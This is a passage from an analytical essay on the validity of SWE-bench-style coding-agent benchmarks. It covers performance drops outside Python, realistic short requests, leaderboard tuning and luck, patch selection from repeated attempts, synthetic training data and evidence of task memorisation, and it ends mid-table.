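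Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) write in *SWE-PolyBench* that "optimizing for a single dataset results in 'overfitted' agents" whose abilities no longer generalise. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Their benchmark has 2,110 instances from 21 repositories: 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. They excluded every repository in SWE-bench, so even the Python tasks come from projects that the scaffolds' developers hadn't been tuning on.

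Rashid and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, adapted three systems:

- Aider normally runs a project's existing tests on each patch, using the Python tool pytest. Supporting every other test tool would have required commands and output readers for each, so they removed this step.
- Agentless received Tree-sitter parsers for the three new languages and commands for running its bug-reproduction scripts in them. It also lost its check against existing tests.
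- SWE-agent needed Python 3.11 and other packages inside each task's software environment, even when the project was in Java. For 129 instances these packages clashed with older system libraries. The team ran those instances in a generic JavaScript environment instead, and 18 still produced no patch.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the systems had these resolve rates.

| System | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript |
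|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 24.1% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| SWE-agent | 24.1% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Agentless | 20.1% | 10.9% | 7.2% | 4.7% |

All three did best in Python, but even there they did much worse than SWE-bench results would suggest. On the Verified leaderboard, the weakest of nine scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resolved 33.6%. The gap may come from differences in the tasks rather than overfitting to SWE-bench's twelve repositories. The gold patches for SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks edit 2.0 files on average, compared with 1.2 in Verified, and they touch 5.8 classes and functions instead of 2.2. Nobody had checked that SWE-PolyBench's tasks were solvable from their descriptions, either. Rashid and colleagues give overfitting as a reason for building the benchmark, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

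A better test of generalisation across repositories is to check whether a design choice helps on both sets of tasks. *The Recall Trap* (2026) does this for a choice about how to pack retrieved code into a prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made a difference of 7.6 points on Verified but showed no benefit on SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks, where the difference was −1.3 points. Both sets of tasks are in Python, so a developer who relied on the Verified result would have expected a benefit that did not appear on other Python projects. The SWE-PolyBench sample had at most 125 tasks, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

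### Splitting a fall between scaffold and tasks

The SWE-PolyBench results make it possible to estimate how much of a fall is specific to one scaffold. Take Aider and Agentless, both running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and move them from Python to TypeScript:

Aider: 24.1 − 13.0 = 11.1 points

Agentless: 20.1 − 4.7 = 15.4 points

Counted in points, 11.1 of the fall is common to both systems and 4.3 is Agentless's own, or 28% of its total.

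However, the two systems started from different levels, so it may be fairer to compare proportions. Aider kept 54% of its Python resolve rate in TypeScript. If Agentless had done the same, it would have scored 20.1 × 0.54, or about 10.8%, but it scored 4.7%. By this measure, 9.3 points of Agentless's fall reflect a decline common to both systems, and the other 6.1 points, or 40% of its fall, are specific to Agentless.

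The proportional result also has stronger statistical support. With only 199 Python tasks, each Python rate has a standard error of about three points, so the 4.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in proportions is about three times its standard error, assuming the four rates are independent.

Neither share directly measures tailoring. If both scaffolds were built for Python, the common part will include some tailoring. Agentless's own part may also include flaws in the adaptation, which its original developers did not write.

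Agentless's extra loss seems to come partly from localisation, judging by the files that each patch edited. In Python, its patches edited 60.9% of the files that the gold patches edit, slightly more than Aider's 58.2%. In TypeScript, its figure fell to 17.5%, while Aider's was 33.3%. Agentless was better than the other two at finding the right code only in Python, as one would expect of a system designed around Python syntax trees.

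On JavaScript, however, a general-purpose design did not guarantee a smaller drop. SWE-agent had the least Python-specific machinery in 2024, but its rate was 73% lower on JavaScript than on Python, compared with drops of 64% for Agentless and 48% for Aider.

Two more recent scaffolds show that a scaffold can do worse outside Python even when it doesn't depend on a Python parser. Ahmad and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on agent records in nine languages. They ran it in the two adapted scaffolds from Multi-SWE-bench and tested it on Verified and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python. With SWE-agent, the model scored 61.7% on Verified and 57.1% on Multilingual. With OpenHands, it scored 60.2% and 48.4%, a drop 7.2 points larger than the 4.6-point drop with SWE-agent. They found that in 5% to 10% of cases in OpenHands, the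 model got stuck in loops and used up its allowance of turns.

### Why scores fall outside Python

Harder tasks may explain some of the differences between languages, but the SWE-PolyBench results suggest that something else was involved. Aider resolved 17.7% of tasks whose gold patch edits one file and 7.9% of those that need five or more, and TypeScript fixes edit 3.1 files on average, compared with 2.0 in Python. But Java fixes are larger still, at 3.6 files and almost ten classes and functions, and all three systems did better in Java than in TypeScript. Patch size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though.

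The results from SWE-bench Multilingual support the same conclusion. Kabir Khandpur built it with the SWE-bench team from 42 repositories, using the same collection method and format as the original. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent resolved 43% of its tasks, compared with 63% of those in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench reports rates of 58% in Rust, 53% in Java, 49% in PHP, 43% in Ruby, 35% in JavaScript and TypeScript, 31% in Go, and 29% in C and C++. Rust had the highest rate even though its gold patches changed more lines on average. The median gold patch overall changes only ten lines, so the tasks were not unusually large.

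No human reviewers rated the difficulty of these tasks, though, and a language's success rate can depend heavily on one project. SWE-agent resolved only 2 of the 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server written in Go. Without Caddy, the Go rate rises from 31% to 39%. In Rust, SWE-agent resolved all 5 tasks from Nushell, a command-line shell, but only 2 of the 7 from Ruff, a code checker.

Build problems probably explain little of the gap in these benchmarks. In SWE-PolyBench, SWE-agent had environment problems on 129 instances. If those environments had worked, it would have solved about 13 of the instances at its overall resolve rate of 10.2%, raising that rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. The effect could be larger in a single language if the failures were concentrated there. Khandpur avoided much of the problem by discarding the roughly 30% of candidate repositories that would not build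 locally or took too long to build or test. Developers can't discard their own projects for being hard to build, so the scores may overstate how well agents work in languages where such projects are common.

There is stronger evidence that the model's training matters. Ahmad and colleagues trained one version of their model on agent records from Python projects alone and another on records from all nine languages. When the model answered without a separate reasoning stage, adding the other languages raised its score on Verified only from 58.6% to 59.8%, but on SWE-bench Multilingual from 43.1% to 57.1%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 15.5 points to 2.7.

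The full collection was also more than four times the size of the Python part, so the second model got more training of every kind. But if quantity were the main reason, the Verified score would probably have risen by more than 1.2 points. Since the same tasks became easier after training, their difficulty can't explain all of the original gap.

SWE-PolyBench offers a weaker hint of the same thing. Aider with Mistral Large resolved 7.0% of the Python tasks and 6.9% of the TypeScript tasks, whereas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet its score fell by almost half from Python to TypeScript. Both models were tested with the same scaffold on the same tasks. The comparison is imprecise because Mistral Large solved only about 14 Python tasks, but it shows that how far a score falls can depend on the model.

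Tailoring is harder to measure now that scaffolds contain less Python-specific code. Khandpur says existing agent systems often rely on Python tools, "effectively overfitting to SWE-bench Verified". But he measured his 20-point gap with SWE-agent, which has few such tools, so most of the gap probably has another cause. He compared SWE-agent's actions on successful and failed tasks, found a similar mix of action types in both, and concluded that the model was the limiting factor. This comparison is suggestive at best, because two searches count as the same type of action even if one looks in the wrong place.

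Results from icat-agent, a newer multi-agent scaffold, give some evidence that tailoring persists. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark covering four languages, it beat Claude Code by 3.7 to 8.5 points depending on the language, and its gains over other scaffolds were generally larger outside Python. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) suggests that earlier systems had concentrated on Python, leaving more room for improvement in other languages. That is plausible, but the gains could also be larger in those languages because the models are weaker there.

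### Newer models on multilingual tasks

The gap between Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual has narrowed a great deal for the best models. Most of the figures below come from Ahmad and colleagues, who collected many of them from developers' own reports. The result for Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, comes from *Before They Can Solve* (2026).

| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Gap in points | Relative drop |
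|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 43% | 20 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 65.0% | 11.2 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 8.0 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.2% | 4.7 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.1% | 70.2% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.0% | 33.5% | 16.5 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52.0% | 17.3% | 34.7 | 67% |

The scaffolds behind many of these scores are unknown, so small differences between rows mean little. But Opus 4.5 lost 6% of its score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lost 32%. Small models can still lose far more. Gemma is an extreme case even among small models, and it was the only outlier among the ten models in its study.

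In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 96.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual over five trials, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*. Its score on Verified can therefore be at most 3.4 points higher. But because the model resolves almost every task, the benchmark can no longer show much about differences between languages.

An average can also hide a low score in one language. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect training records for coding agents, reports 65.7% overall for its best version, with 75.2% in Rust, 72.9% in Java and only 37.3% in Go. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also struggled with the Go tasks. With only 12 to 44 tasks per language, it is hard to tell whether the models are weak in Go or these tasks are unusually difficult.

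*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) draws tasks from 13 languages that earlier benchmarks had mostly neglected, including Haskell, Kotlin, Swift and R, to find ones that are still difficult. Nine models attempted 202 tasks three times each in a scaffold similar to SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 81.5%, the open model Kimi K3 63.7%, and the small Qwen 3.6 27B 16.7%. Opus 5.5 solved 89.1% of the tasks at least once but only 73.8% all three times.

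These scores are lower than the best ones on SWE-bench Multilingual, partly because Dobrovolskii and colleagues filtered out easy tasks. They tried every candidate task three times with another small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and dropped most of those it solved every time. The benchmark has no Python tasks chosen in the same way, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the languages. Scores on such tasks vary widely between models, though the best models can now solve most of them.

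### Short requests in place of issue reports

SWE-bench's issues also differ from the requests developers make to coding assistants. Someone reporting a bug to strangers on GitHub often explains how to reproduce it and what should happen instead, whereas a developer using an assistant may just type "this crashes on empty input, fix it".

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Spandan Garg, Benjamin Steenhoek and Yufan Huang rewrote existing tasks as requests of this kind, using patterns from real interactions between developers and assistants. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that the rewrites changed several properties of the request at once, so a drop in the score could not be traced to any one of them. They designed their own experiment to separate what a request contains from how it is written.

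GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, into categories. For bugs, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and anything else. For features, they were the request itself, the motivation and anything else. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem or requested feature, sometimes with miscellaneous details such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in Verified and SWE-bench Pro were so sparse. The real requests were also casual in tone 87% of the time, while 94% of the benchmark texts were formal.

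Kim and colleagues then made several versions of 381 tasks from the two benchmarks:

1. GPT-5.4 assigned each sentence of the original issue to a category without changing the wording.
2. It rewrote the text in the casual style of SWE-chat, keeping code, error messages and file paths intact.
3. The researchers assembled requests from different combinations of categories. One set matched the mix found in real requests, so about three quarters contained only the problem or the requested feature.

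The code, gold patches and tests stayed the same. Two people checked samples of 100 from each stage, and another model reviewed all the candidate tasks.

Seven models ran in mini-SWE-agent, three times on each version. All of them scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The relative drops were fairly uniform, between 10% and 16%, but large enough to change the ranking, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. Scores fell more on bug fixes than on feature requests, by an average of 9.1 points compared with 3.7.

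The casual style did not cause the lower scores. When four of the models received all the original information in casual language, their average score did not change on bug fixes and fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points on feature requests. This version should have revealed any overfitting to the formal tone of GitHub issues.

Missing information mattered more, though most of it had little effect. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous information from bug reports lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well reduced them by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, leaving out the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points.

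For example, the Django issue asked for an error message to include the invalid value. If the developer had written only that the message was unhelpful, an agent might have reworded it or listed the valid choices instead. Either change could be sensible, but a test that checks for the invalid value would reject both.

Part of the 6.4-point fall may therefore come from tests that check for requirements missing from the shorter request. A human programmer working from the same request could fail them too. The result is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how often an agent will do what a developer wants after one brief message, though it is only weak evidence that the models are worse at repairing code than their scores suggest.

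In practice, an agent could ask what the message should contain, but the experiment did not allow questions. It also did not include the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which might have inferred more of the missing information from the code.

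## How competition for leaderboard rank raises scores

A team that builds a repair system has to choose a model, a prompt, a number of attempts and perhaps some training data. Leaderboard optimisation means choosing the options that score highest on a public test set. This is easy on SWE-bench because anyone can download the tasks, including the tests, and run the grading program as often as their computing budget allows.

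Choosing the best of several attempts can inflate a score without any cheating. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and submits the one that resolves the most. That prompt may be better than the others, but it may also have had a lucky run or happen to suit a few of those tasks. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a test on 500 new tasks of the same kind could, because an advantage that came from luck or from the particular tasks would disappear.

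Teams that aim for a high resolve rate will adopt anything that raises it, including things that don't help with other software, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The top score is also subject to the winner's curse: the winner of a noisy contest tends to have been lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This would affect a leaderboard even if nobody tuned anything, because readers look mainly at the top entry.

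Teams can tune on SWE-bench's development split instead of the test tasks, but readers can't tell from a test score whether a team also tuned on the test tasks.

### Who competes and what they disclose

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined the entries that 77 submitters had made to the Lite and Verified leaderboards by 18 September 2025.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
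| Entries | 79 | 133 |
| Median resolve rate | 32% | 46.6% |
| Highest resolve rate | 60.3% | 76.8% |
| Entries from companies | 32 | 74 |
| Entries from universities | 25 | 42 |
| Open-source entries | 53 (67%) | 82 (61.6%) |

Scores are higher on Verified than on Lite partly because OpenAI removed many unfair tasks. Developers also submitted newer systems mostly to Verified, and the latest Lite entry was from June 2025.

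Companies with fewer than 50 employees submitted 33 of the Verified entries, and large publicly traded companies submitted 25. Many of the entrants sell coding tools, and Martinez and Franch note that companies sometimes use their results in publicity. The median company entry on Verified scored 53.7%, and the median university entry scored 36.4%. The median was 52.2% for closed-source entries and 46.1% for open-source ones, but the best open-source entry scored only 1.6 points below the best closed-source one.

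Teams submit their results as a pull request that includes the grader's output and logs. They don't have to explain how they got those results, and 18 of the 133 Verified entries didn't name a model. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2026), Martinez and Franch defend these light requirements, which let companies show what their technology can do without revealing how it works. But outsiders can't tell how many variants a team tried before it submitted one. A team may test several models and report only the best result. The SWE-agent group at Princeton instead submitted 21 entries for mini-SWE-agent, each with a different model.

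The SWE-rebench team, which runs another benchmark for coding agents, warns that submitters who report their own scores can also present the best of several attempts as a single attempt, or implicitly use information from the final tests. SWE-bench now marks the runs that its own team performed or directly checked.

Even the number of tasks can vary. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, GPT-5's published score covers 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489. Evaluators commonly leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers. If a system resolved 75% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%. The effect seems to be much smaller in practice. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

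### How much luck can add

Imagine 20 systems that would each resolve 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks. Each system attempts 500 of them, and every success or failure is independent of the others. The standard error of one system's score, roughly its typical distance from 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the best system is therefore

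70 + 1.87 × 2.05 ≈ 73.8%.

The winner is no better than the other 19 systems, but its score is almost 4 points too high. That error matters on a leaderboard where the top 30 entries are within 8.8 points of each other.

Four points is an upper bound for 20 equally good entries on a real leaderboard, because they all face the same 500 tasks. In the calculation, each system draws its own tasks, so one might get an easier set than another. On a shared set, easy tasks raise all the scores together and don't help any one entry win.

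Suppose that every system always resolves 300 of the 500 tasks, never resolves another 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. The average score is still 70%, but only the 100 uncertain tasks can separate the systems. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 point, so the best of 20 systems gains about 1.9 points instead of 3.8. In general, sharing the tasks multiplies the expected gain by √(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between two systems' results on the same task (0.76 in this example).

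Teams may also have tried many more variants than the 20 visible entries show. If a team privately tested 100 equally good variants and submitted the best, its expected gain would be 5.1 points with independent tasks and 2.5 points in the shared-task example. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, so luck can decide which system ranks first but can't lift a poor system to the top.

The scores of actual entries differ by more than luck would explain. Martinez and Franch list ten Verified entries that used only Claude 4 Sonnet. The median score was 71.0% and the highest was 76.8%, a gap of 5.8 points. With luck alone, the best of ten would score at most about 3 points above the average, so some of these scaffolds were probably better than others at the 500 tasks.

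A higher rank on SWE-bench does not establish that a system would be better at other tasks. Running the winner a second time would expose any luck in its first run, but not whether its scaffold happens to suit these tasks, because it would have the same advantage again. Ranks also depend on the quality of the tests. When researchers strengthened some weak tests, 11 ranks on the Verified leaderboard changed.

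### Repeated attempts and patch selection

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a system can write several patches for an issue and choose one. SWE-bench accepts such systems on its full Verified leaderboard, where they compete with systems that write only one patch.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a system resolves with one attempt per task. Pass@*k* is the share for which at least one of *k* attempts passes the hidden tests. Best@*k* is the share resolved when the system makes *k* attempts and has to choose one without seeing the hidden tests.

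Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, measured all three with a 32-billion-parameter open model they trained. They let it attempt each Verified task 26 times and compared ways of choosing a patch.

| Method | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Best of 26, chosen by generated tests | 43.7% |
| Best of 26, chosen by a model that reads the attempts | 42.8% |
| Best of 26, chosen by both | 51.0% |
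| At least one of 26 correct | 64.4% |

When a system uses tests to choose among candidate patches, a separate agent explores the repository and writes new tests for the issue. The system keeps the patches that do best on the project's existing tests, then ranks them by how many of the new tests they pass. Patches often tie, and for most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests could distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones.

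The other method uses a model trained on successful and failed attempts. The model reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final patch, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. Its estimates rarely tie, but the agent's own comments can mislead it. In one failed attempt on a SymPy issue, the model paid most attention to the passages where the agent said its fix worked, and judged the patch correct. The combined method uses this model to shortlist patches, then chooses among them by their test results and breaks ties with the model's estimate.

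Most of this gain is real capability. The system never sees the hidden tests, and a company could use the same procedure on a new bug. But the system needs 26 attempts and extra tests, so comparing its 51.0% with another system's single-attempt score is weak evidence of which model is better. Reaching 64.4% would require always picking the correct patch, which only someone with the hidden tests could do. A team that reported this figure as its pass@1 would overstate the system's single-attempt rate by 30 percentage points.

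Some of the 51.0% score may reflect fitting to the benchmark. Jain and colleagues compared their design choices on Verified itself. The shortlist, for example, raised the score from 49.8% to 51.0%, a difference of six tasks. If they kept it because of that result, part of the gain could be luck. Their prompt for writing tests also contains a fixed example from Django, the project that supplies 46% of Verified. The example improved the tests for about 2% of the issues, mainly by helping the model with formatting and giving it background knowledge it lacked. That knowledge would probably be less useful for other projects.

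Other systems have scored higher by selecting from several attempts. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model's score rose from 38.0% to 47.0% when a second model chose among eight attempts. Jain and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% for a single attempt with tools and 70.3% for the best of several.

### Upgrades to the scaffold

Epoch AI's upgrade in February 2026 raised the scores of unchanged models. Such an upgrade can make scores more accurate by removing obstacles that had hidden a model's ability, such as a token limit that cuts off its work.

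The gain from a new scaffold can be hard to establish, even for a well-known open-source system. OpenAI measured GPT-4o with Agentless at 33.2% on Verified in 2024. For the same model with a later version, Agentless 1.5, Zeng and colleagues list 38.8% and Jain and colleagues list 34.0%. The gain from the upgrade is therefore either 5.6 points or 0.8 points, depending on which figure is used.

Some upgrades don't help. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) noticed that their model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, often repeated the same kind of command until it ran out of steps. They changed the scaffold to warn the model and, if it kept repeating itself, to make it choose again. The model repeated itself much less, but its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40.2% to 38.4%. Variations on the idea did no better. They published this result, but leaderboards usually show only the version that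 scored best.

A gain in score reflects real capability if it relies only on information a developer would have when a new issue arrives, and if it also appears on tasks that weren't used to choose the design. The second condition is harder to check. *The Recall Trap* tested a way of packing code into a prompt that used no forbidden information, but it improved results on SWE-bench Verified and not on other Python projects.

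### Training models on tasks of the same form

Teams can also optimise the model itself. Several groups have built large collections of tasks similar to those in SWE-bench. They have a strong commercial model attempt the tasks in a scaffold, then train a smaller open model to imitate the successful attempts.

Three collections from 2025 can be usefully compared because their makers all trained the same base model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which resolves about 7% of Verified without the extra training.

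| Collection | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Records used in training | Score on Verified, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Bugs added to working code | 50,137 | 5,016 | 40.2% |
| R2E-Gym | Past code changes | 4,578 | 3,321 | 34.4% |
| Skywork-SWE | Merged pull requests | 10,169 | 8,209 | 38.0% |

Yang and colleagues reversed SWE-bench's procedure by getting 128 Python projects running and then breaking them, mostly automatically. A language model rewrote functions from their descriptions or inserted mistakes on purpose. A program altered syntax trees, for instance by deleting a condition or changing an operator. Other bugs came from undoing old pull requests or combining several small bugs. A bug became a task if it made at least one passing test fail. The collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

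Jain and colleagues started from commits, the individual changes in a project's history. Most commits have no issue attached and some have no tests, so the team used a language model to write the issue texts and any missing tests. They gave the model the failing tests, which made its descriptions more specific. Zeng and colleagues stayed closest to SWE-bench, applying its procedure to real issues and merged pull requests from 2,531 repositories.

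All three groups excluded the repositories in their test set from training. Yang and colleagues left out all twelve from the start, Zeng and colleagues excluded those in Verified, and Jain and colleagues cut their collection from 8,135 tasks to 4,578 to remove the overlap. The models therefore couldn't have learned the answers from these tasks, though the base model might have seen them earlier. The gains of roughly 30 points are thus also a form of generalisation, from the projects used in this training to different Python projects.

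An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why the exclusion matters. They took a version of SymPy, one of the twelve projects, from just before 2022, created bugs in it and trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 700 records of fixing them. The model's score on 22 later SymPy tasks from Verified rose from 33.3% to 42.4%. That is a difference of only two tasks, but a smaller model trained only on SymPy also outscored one trained on 100 projects by almost as much. If training on old versions of Django also raised the score on Django tasks by nine points, the overall Verified score would rise by about four points, with no test tasks in the training data.

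However, SWE-smith was not completely independent of Verified. A model wrote its issue texts, and each prompt included a randomly chosen Verified issue as an example of style. This passed on no fixes, and it doesn't seem to have raised scores. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on a subset of tasks, it scored 7.7% with the model-written issue texts and 7.8% with the original ones from GitHub.

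SWE-smith selected training data by its effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. A small model was trained on one kind of bug at a time, and it scored 9.2% with undone pull requests, 8.8% with rewritten functions, 8.6% with altered syntax trees and 5.7% with deliberate mistakes. The final model's training data then included many more records of undone pull requests and rewritten functions. Selecting data this way is leaderboard optimisation, but it was done openly and is normal in the field.

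The choice of bug type probably added little to the final score through luck, because the three best types performed too similarly to tell apart. It is more likely to have brought the training data closer to SWE-bench's tasks. Yang and colleagues had expected bugs made by undoing pull requests to work best because they resemble SWE-bench the most.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a model whose score on Verified rose from 22.0% to 64.0% after training on a large collection of real tasks. In a controlled comparison, training on SWE-smith, a synthetic dataset, gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a set of only 2,438 real GitHub tasks. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. But the test also consisted of real GitHub tasks, so the result may partly reflect their similarity to the SWE-Gym tasks.

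### How the trained models do elsewhere

The best check for fitting would be to test these models on new Python tasks from projects outside both the training data and SWE-bench. Jain and colleagues report results only on Verified and Lite, which draw on the same projects. Martinez and Franch note that Zeng and colleagues found much lower resolve rates on their own 10,169 tasks than models reach on Verified. But the gold patches for those tasks change 74 lines on average, compared with 14 in Verified, so the tasks may simply be harder.

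Yang and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM-32B on SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains no Python. Training had raised the model's score on Verified by 33.4 points, but it raised the Multilingual score by only 1.9, from 6.5% to 8.4%. The trained model scored 79% lower on Multilingual than on Verified, in relative terms, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same scaffold scored 26% lower, falling from 58.2% to 43%. In some of the records that Yang and colleagues checked, the trained model had written Python-like code into files in other languages.

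This is strong evidence that the gain was narrow, but the cause may be training only on Python rather than anything specific to SWE-bench. Ahmad and colleagues later closed most of a similar gap by adding training records in other languages.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tested the same model, under the name SWE-smith-32B, on the 731 public tasks of their harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and it resolved 6.8%. All the Pro scores below come from SWE-agent runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task.

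| Model | Verified | Pro, public set | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith-32B | 40.2% | 6.8% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 4.9% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.0% | 17.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 25.9% | 60% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the fairest, because both models also used SWE-agent on Verified. Claude Sonnet 4's Verified score is the median of the ten leaderboard entries that used only that model, and GPT-5's is from its best leaderboard entry. The scaffolds for these two models therefore differed between the two benchmarks.

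Most of the model's fall from 40.2% to 6.8% must come from things that also affect GPT-4o, such as harder tasks, rather than from overfitting to SWE-bench. GPT-4o, which nobody had trained on SWE-smith's tasks, lost almost the same proportion of its score. The difference between the two relative drops is 4 percentage points, about as large as its standard error.

Scores this close to zero also make such comparisons unreliable, a problem known as a floor effect. A model that starts at 23% can lose at most 23 points. SWE-smith-32B fell by 33.4 points and GPT-4o by 18.1, which makes the trained model look much worse, but GPT-4o started with a lower score. Relative drops correct for the starting level, but they all approach 100% when every weak model ends up near zero, whatever the reason for the failures. A few tasks can then noticeably change the comparison. If SWE-smith-32B had kept the same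 proportional advantage over GPT-4o that it had on Verified, it would have scored 8.6% on Pro, which is 13 more of the 731 tasks than it solved.

The odds of resolving a task (resolved tasks divided by unresolved ones) are less sensitive to the floor. From Verified to Pro, the odds fell by a factor of 9.2 for SWE-smith-32B, 5.8 for GPT-4o, 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.3 for GPT-5. The trained model's drop in odds is therefore within the range of the general models' drops.

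The limits on turns and cost also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the same tasks in another set of runs, for which Deng and colleagues mention no cost limit. The limits may have lowered SWE-smith-32B's score too. Even with up to 75 steps on Verified, 53% of its failures were runs that hit a limit.

The training does seem to have taught SWE-smith-32B something that carries over to Pro. Qwen-3 32B, a newer general model of the same size, resolved only 3.4% of the Pro tasks, half as many as SWE-smith-32B. But SWE-smith-32B's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17.2 points on Verified to 1.9 points on Pro, which is small enough to be chance. The gap on Verified would have been little help in choosing between those two models for work like Pro's.

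## Evidence that models have seen the tasks and their solutions

Excluding SWE-bench's repositories from a new training set doesn't remove what the base model has already learned. The leading models' developers train on large amounts of public code and rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it contains a given fix.

When training data are open, researchers can search them for benchmark tasks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for exact text in web-scale collections, reports finding SWE-bench entries in them, since the benchmark's text came from web pages. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that looked for duplicates of benchmark tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, and found a leakage rate of 10.6%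 for SWE-bench Verified.

Such searches establish contamination but not memorisation. For closed models, researchers have to rely on the model's behaviour, typically by giving it too little information to solve a task and checking whether it gets the answer anyway.

### Recalling a fix and knowing a project

Three kinds of knowledge can help a model with a Django issue. Instance recall is knowledge of that task's own fix or tests. Repository familiarity is an experienced contributor's knowledge of where the code is, what the classes do and what the project's coding conventions are. General coding skill is whatever would also help on a project the model has never seen.

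Instance recall makes a score invalid for almost any purpose, because a newly reported bug has no existing fix for the model to recall. Repository familiarity helps someone who maintains Django, so a fair score for work on Django should include it. It doesn't help a company with private code, so the score will be too high for that company's purposes. Most readers take the score to measure general skill, and it doesn't matter if the model acquired that skill by reading Django.

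*BenchChecker* (2026) found that on RepoBench, a code completion benchmark, having a task's repository in the training data raised the rate of exact matches by up to 60% compared with unseen repositories.

GPT-5.2's solution to the task django__django-14725 is ambiguous evidence of contamination. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found this remark in the model's written reasoning: "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django added the parameter in version 4.1 and describes it in its release notes, so the model could have learned about it without seeing SWE-bench.

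One test for such cases is whether a Django maintainer could have known the fact on the day the issue appeared. The maintainer would have known which file to open, but not about `edit_only`, which did not exist until the developers resolved the issue. Knowing about `edit_only` therefore meant knowing part of the answer. By this test, GPT-5.2 benefited from instance recall, even if it learned about `edit_only` from a general source.

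This kind of contamination is very hard to prevent, because a company could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still leave in the release notes and every later version of Django. The task was also one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, devised three tests for memorisation. In one, they gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the text of an issue and the name of its repository, and asked for the full path of one file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file that the gold patch edits. For the username issue, the only correct answer is `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`.

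Liang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with a sample from the rest of SWE-bench, with more recent issues from the same repositories, and with issues from seven popular Python projects outside the benchmark, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. Some issues reveal the answer by quoting a file path or an import statement, so the researchers also scored the models without those issues.

| Tasks | Number | Range across ten models | Average | Average without issues that show paths |
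|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
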